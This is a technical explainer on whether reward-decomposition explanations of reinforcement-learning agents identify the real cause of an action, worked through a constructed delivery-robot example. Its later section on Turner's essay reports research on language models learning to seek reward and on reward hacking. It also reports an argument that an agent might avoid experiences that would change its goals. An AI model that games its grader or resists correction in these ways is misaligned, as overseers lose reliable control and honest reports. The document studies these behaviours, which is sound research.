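# Testing whether reward-component explanations say why a trained agent acted

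## What a reward-component explanation says

A reward-component explanation is an account of why a computer agent trained by reinforcement learning preferred one action to another. It splits the agent's reward into named parts, such as time, collisions and battery use, and shows which parts favour the action the agent took. Engineers use these explanations to find faults in agents, and some now propose them as evidence for regulators. The explanations are based on forecasts of reward, which may not be what caused the action. For example, an explanation may show that collision risk favoured a robot's turn, but if the robot's policy was imperfectly trained, it may have turned for some other reason.

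### Rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the setting as a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent uses what it observes to choose again. The *state* is the information that describes the situation at one moment. For a robot in a corridor, it might include the robot's position, battery charge and distance to the nearest person. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Each action brings a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as high as possible. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process when what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

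Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight when γ is 0.99 but practically none when γ is 0.9.

Reward-component explanations rest on the *Q-function*. For a state s and an action a, it gives the expected discounted total of reward if the agent takes a now and follows its policy π from then on:

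$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\cdots\;\big|\;\text{start in } s,\ \text{first action } a\,\big]$$

Here r_t is the reward R(s_t, a_t) for the state and action at step t, and 𝔼 is an average over random outcomes. The first action can be any action, including one the policy would never pick, so we can compare the action taken with one passed over. The policy chooses every later action. The Q-value of a left turn therefore depends on what this particular robot would do after turning left, even if it would act badly.

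A Q-value alone explains very little. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-value doesn't show which. Yet designers nearly always build rewards out of parts. In another of their examples, the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth, but the agent received only the total.

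Suppose, then, that the reward is a sum of components, R = Σ R_c, with one component c for each named part. The Q-function splits in the same way:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even when the parts depend on each other, as time and collisions surely do. Each term $Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$ is a *component value*, the expected discounted total of one reward component after the agent takes action a and then follows π. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for a weighted sum. It also points out that a component may be a non-linear function of the state, as long as the components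 combine by addition.

Component values add up to the agent's total value as long as they all refer to the same policy. Algorithms for learning component values differ in whether they meet this condition, and values that each assume a different policy may not have a meaningful sum. When the condition is met, the values add up even for a bad policy, such as that of a robot that repeatedly drives into walls.

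### Comparing two actions

Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, turned this arithmetic into an explanation, and Juozapaitis and colleagues gave it the form used below. The *reward difference explanation*, or RDX, lists the gap between two actions on every component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry in the RDX is a reason for the chosen action a₁, a negative entry is a reason for the alternative a₂, and the entries sum to the difference between the two actions' total Q-values. A bar chart displays the RDX with one bar per component.

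With a dozen components the chart becomes hard to take in, so there is a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation* or MSX. It has two halves. The first half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages put together. To find it, add up the sizes of the negative differences and call the total d:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

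In practice, a program adds the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. If two sets of the same size both exceed d, the explanation uses the one with the larger sum.

The second half, MSX⁻, answers a natural follow-up: why does the explanation need every one of those advantages? Drop the smallest of them and call what remains v. Then MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs v, and again the larger disadvantages take precedence:

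$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}(-\Delta_c)>v$$

For example, if the differences are +5, +4, −6 and −2, the disadvantages total 8. Neither advantage alone exceeds that, so MSX⁺ contains both, with a total of 9. Removing the smaller advantage leaves 5. The disadvantage of 6 exceeds this by itself, so MSX⁻ contains only that disadvantage. If the chosen action is better on every component, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, so MSX⁺ and MSX⁻ are both empty.

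Erwig and colleagues tried their first version, which had only the positive half, on a small grid where an agent gathers fruit and random lightning can kill it. They used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state the agent's best move was to the right. Compared with going up, that move had disadvantages totaling 0.20, and it took three fruits, worth 0.22 together, to outweigh them. Compared with going left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. The explanation of the same move therefore changes with the alternative, so anyone who reports an MSX has to name the alternative too. Under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs, and this brevity is a large part of the method's appeal.

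### A delivery robot

The following example is constructed. A delivery robot reaches a junction and can go straight on through a busy corridor or take a detour around it. Its reward has three components, all of them costs, and its component values are these:

| Reward component | Detour | Straight on | Difference (detour minus straight on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Collision | −1 | −9 | +8 |
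| Battery | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −10 | −12 | +2 |

The robot takes the detour. The last column is the RDX. The detour is worse by 4 on time and 2 on battery, a total of 6. Its advantage of 8 on collision is enough to outweigh both, so MSX⁺ is {collision}. Removing that single advantage leaves v = 0, which either drawback would exceed. Time is the larger of the two, so MSX⁻ is {time}. The short explanation therefore omits battery use, which the RDX includes.

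Put into English for the building manager, this becomes "it took the detour to avoid a collision", perhaps with "although it takes longer" at the end. That sentence goes further than the table, though most people would readily accept it. The table compares the collision cost the robot is forecast to incur on each route. The word "to" turns that comparison into the reason for the turn. Someone could fill in the whole table correctly by running each route thousands of times in a simulator, without examining the mechanism that made the robot turn.

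Researchers readily take this extra step. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down gently, and looked at the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing near the landing pad. The MSX consisted mainly of two *shaping rewards*, small bonuses and penalties that designers add to guide learning, here for velocity and distance to the pad. From patterns like this, they concluded that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the policies and that the reward for the real task hardly influenced decisions. Both conclusions are causal, and they had some warrant for the agents in that study because of how those agents chose actions.

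### Where the choice comes from

Agents like those in that study have no separate policy. They estimate each component's value for each available action, add up the estimates for each action, and take the action with the highest total. The bar chart therefore shows the numbers the agent used to decide. If the robot works like this, its collision estimates of −1 and −9 were two of the six numbers it added, and one can redo the sums without them to see which action has the higher total.

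Many modern agents instead have two separate networks, an *actor* that takes in the state and outputs an action, and a *critic* that estimates values. This design is especially common when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or pump voltages, because there is no short list of actions to compare. During training, each update shifts the actor towards actions that the critic estimates to have higher value. After training, the actor can run alone, so deleting the critic would not change the agent's actions.

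MacGlashan and colleagues show how to add component values to agents of this type. Their method replaces the critic's single output with one output per reward component, trains each output on its own part of the reward, and sums the outputs before each update of the actor. They apply it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random, and they treat that bonus as one more component. The component values influence the actor through this training, but the actor does not take them as input when it acts.

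The distinction would matter less if training always produced an optimal policy. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest true Q-value in every state, so the actor's choice would at least match an action to which the critic assigns the highest value. Real policies are *approximate*, meaning that they fall short of the best possible policy for their training reward because training time, data or network capacity was limited. MacGlashan and colleagues list several causes, including inputs that lack the information needed for good predictions, too little exploration, and value estimates for earlier states that never come to reflect distant rewards.

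An actor can also choose a poor action when its critic is accurate. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) gives an example from a pendulum-balancing task in which parts of the action range are off limits. The Q-function there has several peaks across the possible actions, and the actor climbed the nearest one and stayed there, although another was higher. According to the paper, this can happen even with an optimal Q-function. *AFU* (Perrin-Gilbert, 2024) explains why actors are prone to this. A slight shift in the critic's estimates changes the height of the best peak only slightly, but it can move the peak's location from one end of the action range to the other, and an actor that moves by small steps has trouble following. In such a state, the critic's component values can favor one action while the actor takes another. More awkwardly,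 the two may agree in some other state for largely unrelated reasons.

### Accurate and faithful

Component values are *accurate* if they match the rewards the agent would actually collect by following its policy. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what caused the agent's choice. An explanation can be faithful even if the component values are inaccurate, and unfaithful even if they are accurate.

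Inaccurate value estimates can still explain an agent's behaviour, as one agent trained by Juozapaitis and colleagues shows. In a grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent stood directly below the treasure. The correct move was up, but the agent moved right into a wall and kept doing so until the episode ended. For every move that did not end the episode, it predicted gold in addition to the treasure, although its policy never went to collect that gold. The component values were badly inaccurate, but the agent chose its moves by adding them, so the predicted gold did contribute to its choice. "It went right for the gold" is therefore a faithful explanation.

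The delivery robot can illustrate the opposite case, again with invented details. Suppose the robot has an actor that learned on its training routes to turn wherever there is a yellow stripe on the floor. This junction has a stripe. The corridor ahead is also crowded, and every number in the table is correct. The explanation "it took the detour to avoid a collision" is then based on accurate values but gives the wrong cause for this turn, because the robot would have turned even if the corridor had been empty.

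Other papers use "faithful" in related senses. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common measure for reinforcement learning, which is how far the agent's performance falls when the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical are removed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models that explain their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Both measures are useful, but an explanation can be faithful in the second sense without being faithful in the causal sense. If stripes and crowds usually go together, "it avoids collisions" will predict most of the yellow-stripe robot's turns, even though avoiding collisions isn't why it turns.

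### The method in use

Reward decomposition is a standard tool. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers. Ten of them explain single actions by the reward the agent expects, and eight of those ten use reward decomposition. Saulières writes that to understand a choice, it is "sufficient to look at the type of reward" that the agent seeks to maximise. Whether this is sufficient is in doubt for an approximate policy with its own actor. The method has also spread beyond games. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) puts it first among the explanation methods it describes for reinforcement learning, and *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (2024) applies it to simulated dogfights.

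Air traffic control has drawn particular interest because a human controller is accountable for whatever the machine recommends. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control*, a master's thesis at Delft, applied reward decomposition to air traffic control. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer one aircraft around a no-fly zone and plan to add reward decomposition. Their published results are saliency maps, which show how sensitive the agent's value estimates are to each input, and include no component values.

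The most developed proposal comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the British air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose total reward is a weighted sum of parts, with weights chosen by trying many configurations. The project's case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, considers what would make such an agent's behaviour explainable enough in a hypothetical supervised trial in live airspace. It suggests "reward-component attribution" as one line of argument, which means splitting the reward into keeping to the route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding needless commands, then examining how the balance among the three shaped what the agent learned. The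 case study recommends this mainly for describing the policy as a whole to developers and regulators, and does not claim to have done it. This caution is sensible because the agent has separate actor and critic networks, and the critic rates situations, not individual clearances, so an RDX for one recommended turn would need estimates that the critic does not supply.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains single decisions in plain English. The system uses five language-model agents, which run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default, to answer questions about a trained controller. When someone asks what reward the controller can expect from an action, one language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each component separately. Others check the new code and repair it when it fails. The system then simulates what happens after the action, records how much of each component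 the controller receives and when, and has a language model describe the resulting charts.

They tested it on four connected water tanks, where the controller sets two pump voltages to hold two of the tanks at target levels. The reward splits into three penalties, one for the error in each target tank and one for abrupt voltage changes. They report from the charts that the controller "initially focused on" the second tank and later reduced both errors. GPT-4.1 matched about 97% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. That figure measures how well the system interprets questions. They judged the explanations by inspection.

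The controller in this test is a SAC agent, so an actor set the voltages, using water levels and errors as inputs. A language model wrote the code for the separate reward components after training had ended. Simulating the consequences of a voltage cannot establish why the actor chose it, even if a good simulator makes the component values accurate to several decimal places. The actor may hold something like these components in its inner layers, since it learned from a reward that contained all three costs. A fluent paragraph about what the controller "focused on" makes it easy to miss that the simulation hasn't established the actor's reasons.

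The delivery robot raises the same problem. Its critic estimates that the detour has a collision advantage of +8 and a total advantage of +2, and its actor took the detour. Did the expected collision penalty cause the actor to take it?

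## Decide which causal claim the explanation makes

The answer depends on what "because" means. "It took the detour because of the collision penalty" can make any of four claims:

- On the *outcome reading*, the detour in fact leads to a lower collision cost than the corridor does.
- On the *estimate reading*, an estimate of collision cost entered the computation that chose the detour.
- On the *foresight reading*, the policy represents the collision that lies ahead in the corridor and uses that representation to choose.
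- On the *training reading*, the collision penalty shaped the policy during training, and the policy turns here as a result.

All four readings are causal claims, but they concern different causes. In the outcome reading, the turn is the cause and the collision cost is its effect. The estimate and foresight readings describe a *run-time effect*, which acts on the choice while the robot stands at the junction. The training reading describes a *training effect*, which was complete before the robot reached the building. An engineer needs the training reading to predict whether a heavier collision penalty would change the next version of the robot. Run-time effects matter to a building manager who wants to know whether the robot will still turn when the corridor is empty.

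Everyday speech blurs these claims. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) separate "why" meaning "what caused it" from "why" meaning "what for". They also draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who distinguishes the reasons for an action from the history that produced those reasons. For a trained agent, that history includes the reward function. About three in four of people's explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons. A manager who hears the explanation "to avoid a collision" will therefore probably take it as the robot's reason, which is a run-time claim, even if the engineer who wrote it had only compared outcomes.

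### What the action brings about

The outcome reading is the easiest to establish. It holds if the detour's true collision value, under the robot's own policy, is higher than the corridor's. It fails if running both routes many times from the same junction, with the same policy taking over afterwards, shows that the detour doesn't reduce collision cost. The reading can apply to any agent, even a robot that tosses a coin at every junction, which would satisfy it about half the time in a crowded building.

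Some research that uses causal language is about outcomes in this sense. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a policy's actions as it runs and record how the total reward changes. From these records they learn a simplified causal model of why the policy succeeds or fails. Because they intervene on the actions, their model can support causal claims about what actions lead to, but whatever made the policy choose an action comes earlier in the causal chain. A method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, which Saulières reviews, answers a question about a choice, "why does the agent choose action a and not b?", with information about results, the probability of success after each action.

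Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues go further and compute "intentions", but from observed behaviour alone. They watch an agent act, sort what they see into simplified states, and count how often each action and each next state follows. An observer then proposes a *desire*, such as delivering soup in the cooking game Overcooked, defined by an action $a_d$ that fulfils it in certain states. The agent's intention in state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

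$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p}P(p)\,P(a_d\mid \text{last state of } p)$$

The sum runs over every path p from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. In one state, an agent's intention to deliver soup was 0.82. The method explains an action by how much the action raises this probability. It needs no access to the agent's program, internal state or reward function, so an auditor can use it on a closed system. For the same reason, it describes only outcomes and assigns the same intentions to any two agents that behave alike, whatever happens inside them.

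### Estimates that enter the choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues have a good case for the estimate reading. An earlier type of minimal explanation assumed the worst possible value for every reason it left out. They use the agent's actual predictions instead, because "that is ultimately what the preferences are based on". This is true of their agents, which choose by adding up those predictions. Apart from random exploration, the state affects the action only through them.

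Suppose the delivery robot adds up its estimates for each route and takes the route with the higher total. If someone changes the corridor's collision estimate from −9 to −6, the corridor's total rises from −12 to −9, which beats the detour's −10, and the robot goes straight on. If no change to its collision estimates stopped the robot from turning, the estimate reading would be false.

The estimate reading can be true even when the estimate is wrong. If a smudged camera makes this robot detect people who aren't there, the estimate of −9 still sends it round the detour. The outcome reading is false in that case, because the robot would have incurred no collision penalty in the empty corridor.

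The argument also covers some agents that search ahead. A reply in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In each simulated game, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. Its value estimates therefore affect its choices, although they estimate its chance of winning and have no separate components.

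The argument does not extend to a robot with a separate actor. For such a robot, "preferences" could mean the critic's ranking of the two routes or the actor's choice between them. The critic's ranking depends on the predicted values, as Juozapaitis and colleagues say, but the actor chooses a route without using them. Any evidence that the actor computes something similar would have to come from the actor itself.

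### What a value leaves out

Even when an estimate did enter the choice, the same number could stand for different futures. Ignoring discounting, a collision value of −9 could represent a 9% chance of a crash with a penalty of 100, or nine certain brushes against people's bags with a penalty of 1 each. Someone who hears "to avoid a collision" will imagine a particular future, which the value does not specify.

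Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, tried to explain actions by the future the agent expects. They call this future the agent's "intended outcome", and they argue that nobody can in general recover it from a trained Q-function. Their proof uses a tiny environment. The agent starts in state s₀ and can go up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward for either move. In each of those states it has two further moves, one worth 2 and one worth 1, and then the episode ends. An agent that always picks the better final move collects 2 whichever way it started, so

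$$Q^*(s_0,\text{up})=Q^*(s_0,\text{down})=2$$

Two policies are optimal, and both have a value of 2 at the start, so nobody can tell from that value which route the agent expects to follow.

The proof assumes that several optimal policies exist and that the explainer has only the values. The example is deterministic and undiscounted, and the agent stores its Q-values in a table, though Yau and colleagues say the same reasoning applies to any value-based method. They state their theorem for every environment with more than one optimal policy, but a single counterexample supports only the narrower claim that no method can work in all of these environments.

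Someone with a simulator could find the agent's whole route after it goes up, because the full Q-table shows which move it will make next. That simulation shows what the agent will do now, but Yau and colleagues want to know which future went into the learned value. The two can differ if training used a different environment or a narrow set of recorded experience, or if the learning method was biased.

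Splitting the reward resolves some of this ambiguity. The component values at s₀ would distinguish the routes if the two final rewards of 2 were gold on one route and treasure on the other, but not if both were gold. Yau and colleagues describe their method as complementary to reward decomposition and note that one could split a Q-value by both future state and reward type at once.

### Collecting the information during training

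Their remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-table they keep a *belief map* H. For each state and action, it holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state–action pair. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, the program makes a matching update to the map:

$$H(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow H(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma H(s_{t+1},a^{*})-H(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

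Here α is the learning rate, $\mathbf 1_{s_t,a_t}$ marks the current visit, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The Q-value update has the same form, with the reward in place of the visit marker. If both tables start at zero, then at every point in training

$$\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a')=Q(s,a)$$

Multiplying the expected visits to each place by the reward there, then summing, gives the Q-value exactly. The proof is by induction, since both sides of the equation start at zero and each update moves them by the same fraction towards targets that already match. The proof requires a table-based learner and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The map does not change what the agent learns.

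Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and a taxi that picks up passengers. One blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands and tended to stop taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, but a forward simulation did not show this. In the taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity described in the proof.

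The belief map does not establish the foresight reading, because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value and never uses H. Deleting the map would leave its behaviour unchanged. Yau and colleagues state that they "do not try to understand the internal computations" behind the agent's values, and that their maps show what the agent learned in training, not how it behaves at test time. The map forecasts outcomes and supports the outcome reading when the forecast is accurate, but the blackjack player's forecast was inaccurate.

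The map does add detail to the estimate reading. In the table-based case, it breaks down the number that determines the choice, so it shows how much of the robot's −9 came from each stretch of corridor. It doesn't show what the robot would have learned if one of those stretches had been safe. With deep networks the breakdown is only approximate, because a second network learns the map from a random start and the map no longer matches that number exactly. Yau and colleagues warn that people could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and in an extreme case blame the wrong party for an accident.

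### Finding foresight inside a network

An agent that explicitly searches through possible futures satisfies the foresight reading by design, provided the search predicts the outcome in question. If a network maps inputs straight to actions, researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether it satisfies that reading. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that performs three rounds of internal computation before each move and has no built-in model of the game.

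They first trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. This comparison is necessary because if the board alone were enough to predict the agent's moves, the network might not represent them at all. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it more time to compute, the plan they decoded became steadily more accurate.

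They then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction vectors to the network's activity to represent that the agent would never step on squares along the short route and would take a first step along the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30% of cases, with large variation between vectors. In 200 more levels, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% with random vectors.

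The edits make this evidence causal. A probe alone shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The equivalent test for the delivery robot would be to find a prediction of the coming collision in the actor's activity, erase it, and see whether the robot goes straight on. If it still turns, that would be evidence against the foresight reading. Failing to find the prediction would be weaker evidence, since the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

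The Sokoban result also concerns future moves, not rewards. An agent can plan a route without representing the reward or penalty for each part of it. Evidence that the robot plans its path would therefore not show whether it plans to avoid collisions.

### What the reward did during training

The training reading suits a robot with a separate actor, because reward affects the actor only through training. The reading is false if robots trained the same way but without the collision penalty turn at this junction just as often. It can apply to any agent whose training reward included the component, but not to a hand-written controller.

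Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent doesn't necessarily come to want the reward it is trained on, so a policy trained on a penalty isn't necessarily trying to avoid that penalty. In one of the essay's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are about recognising, grabbing and dropping trash, so the updates strengthen those computations. They don't strengthen button-seeking, because nothing in the robot is yet concerned with the button. Turner describes this process as reward "chiseling cognitive grooves" into an agent. Turner would call an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably preferred reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward.

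One objection is that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If only the goal is ever red, for instance, training favours heading for red things as strongly as collecting reward. Mathematical guarantees that learning will find an optimal policy don't support the objection, Turner argues, because they depend on the agent trying everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A later note limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earned. Turner expects the main lessons to carry over to closely related methods in which an actor learns from a critic.

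The yellow-stripe robot is an example of what Turner describes. Suppose that the stripes in its training buildings always marked crowded junctions, so the collision penalty trained it to turn at stripes. The training reading is then true. The outcome reading is also true today, because this corridor happens to be crowded. The estimate and foresight readings are both false, because the robot is responding to the stripes. Now suppose instead that the stripes had marked shortcuts and the time penalty had trained the robot to turn at them. The detour would still avoid a collision today, but the collision penalty would have played no part in the turn, either during training or now.

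Turner's argument has less force against explanations that cite the penalized event than against those that cite the penalty. A robot could represent people in its path and steer around them without representing any penalty. It would then be true that the robot turned to avoid a collision, but false that it turned to avoid the penalty. The two claims are easy to confuse in reward-component explanations because the component and the event usually share a name.

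In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, "do what will be rewarded" tends to get more reward than "do the task", so training should favour it over time. The two policies get the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. The researcher Steve Byrnes answers that an agent may come to want the task early on, while reward and task still coincide, and may then avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden finds this less plausible when there are always small mismatches between the two, as there are when people give the rewards and can be pleased by appearances.

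*When is reward ever the optimization target* replies differently, arguing that a model-free method can produce a policy that does track reward. In a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull left and keeps pulling left after someone swaps the levers. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards, trained by the same method, can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further training. Knowing which algorithm trained a policy therefore isn't enough to determine what the policy computes at run time.

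Experiments on language models give Christiano's side some support. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as the causal sensitivity of behaviour to beliefs about what a grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, that prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style. During reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training, the gap trended upwards, while comparable gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. As a check, they measured a version of another model that had been trained in reward hacking, and found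 a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original.

This is strong evidence that a policy can come to respond to reward at run time. It does not show that reward is the model's final goal, because the definition also covers a model that tries to satisfy its grader as a means to something else. Turner argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the original essay was never about models that exploit loopholes in their task specifications. Language models are also trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins, unlike a delivery robot whose only inputs are distances and floor markings.

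Good behaviour in training can't show why any of these systems acted as it did. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI that pursues reward, one with a patchwork of learned habits and one with some unrelated long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. The yellow-stripe robot and a robot that watches for people would likewise have earned the same rewards in buildings where every crowded junction had a stripe.

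### The test each reading needs

Anyone who writes "because of the collision penalty" should state which of the four claims they mean, since evidence for one may not support the others. All the examples in the table use the delivery robot.

| Reading | Agents it can apply to | Test it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the detour lowers collision cost | Any agent whose actions someone can try out | Run both routes many times from the same state, with the same policy afterwards | The detour saves no collision cost |
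| Estimate: a collision estimate entered the choice | Agents that compute such an estimate as they act, above all those that add component values | Change the collision estimate and hold everything else fixed | The robot turns whatever the estimate is |
| Foresight: the policy represents the coming collision and uses it | Agents that search ahead, and networks that may have learned to | Find the prediction inside the policy, then edit it | Erasing the prediction leaves the turn unchanged |
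| Training: the collision penalty shaped the policy | Agents whose training reward included the penalty | Retrain without the penalty, over several runs | The retrained robots turn here just as often |

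## Check that the component values are accurate

The outcome reading depends on the component values being accurate. If the robot's table puts the corridor's collision value at −9, a robot that goes straight on and then follows its usual policy should collect an average of −9 in collision reward. Component values can be wrong for two reasons. Some learning rules estimate future rewards under a policy the robot doesn't follow, and more training won't correct that. Others estimate future rewards under the right policy, but do so inaccurately.

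### Whose future the values describe

Most value-learning agents don't wait for the end of an episode before updating a value. After each step, the learning rule takes the reward that has just arrived and adds the current estimate of everything that comes later, a shortcut known as *bootstrapping*. For component c, the update is

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

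Here s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. The environment supplies the reward and the next state, but the algorithm has to supply a′, the assumed next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in how they choose a′: the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), decomposed-reward SARSA (drSARSA) and decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ).

| Algorithm | Next action a′ | Policy the values describe |
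|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component c alone | A different policy for each component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next, including random exploration | The exploring policy used in training |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all components | The greedy policy, which always takes the highest total |

A constructed example shows how much this matters. After its detour, the delivery robot can finish the trip by ramp or by lift. The ramp costs 5 in time and nothing in collisions. The lift costs 1 in time and 6 in collisions, because people crowd into it. The ramp's total of −5 beats the lift's −7, so the robot takes the ramp. Leaving out battery use and discounting, these are the values that each rule passes back to the detour, if the robot explores on 10% of visits by picking either route at random:

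| Algorithm | Time | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | −1 (by lift) | 0 (by ramp) | −1 |
| drSARSA | −4.8 | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| drQ | −5 | 0 | −5 |

HRA's total of −1 combines the lift's speed with the ramp's safety, but no robot can make a trip that has both. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, since a value function for one component is often simpler than one for the whole task. The method reached above-human scores at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledged that its training target is "generally not consistent", meaning that acting on perfectly learned values may not give the best policy.

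Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fault to the order of two operations. HRA takes the best action for each component and then adds, when it should add first:

$$\sum_c\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_c Q_c(s',a)$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component at once. Otherwise HRA overestimates, and the agent may stall. Suppose an agent can reach either of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching one ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, HRA values going to a goal at 1 but waiting one step at 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each component's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that component's goal next. The agent therefore waits forever and collects nothing. Laroche and colleagues saw this in a maze game with fruit and ghosts, where an agent trained this way with γ = 0.9 went to the centre and stayed there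 until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but its component values were still based on different future behaviour, so good play isn't evidence that the component values are right.

van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version that averages over all next actions equally. Its component values do describe a single policy and have a meaningful total, but that policy moves at random. The agent itself picks the action with the highest total, so an explanation from this version would show the delivery robot's manager the collision costs of a robot that wanders. According to Laroche and colleagues, such agents are overcautious near danger and would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walker might fall off.

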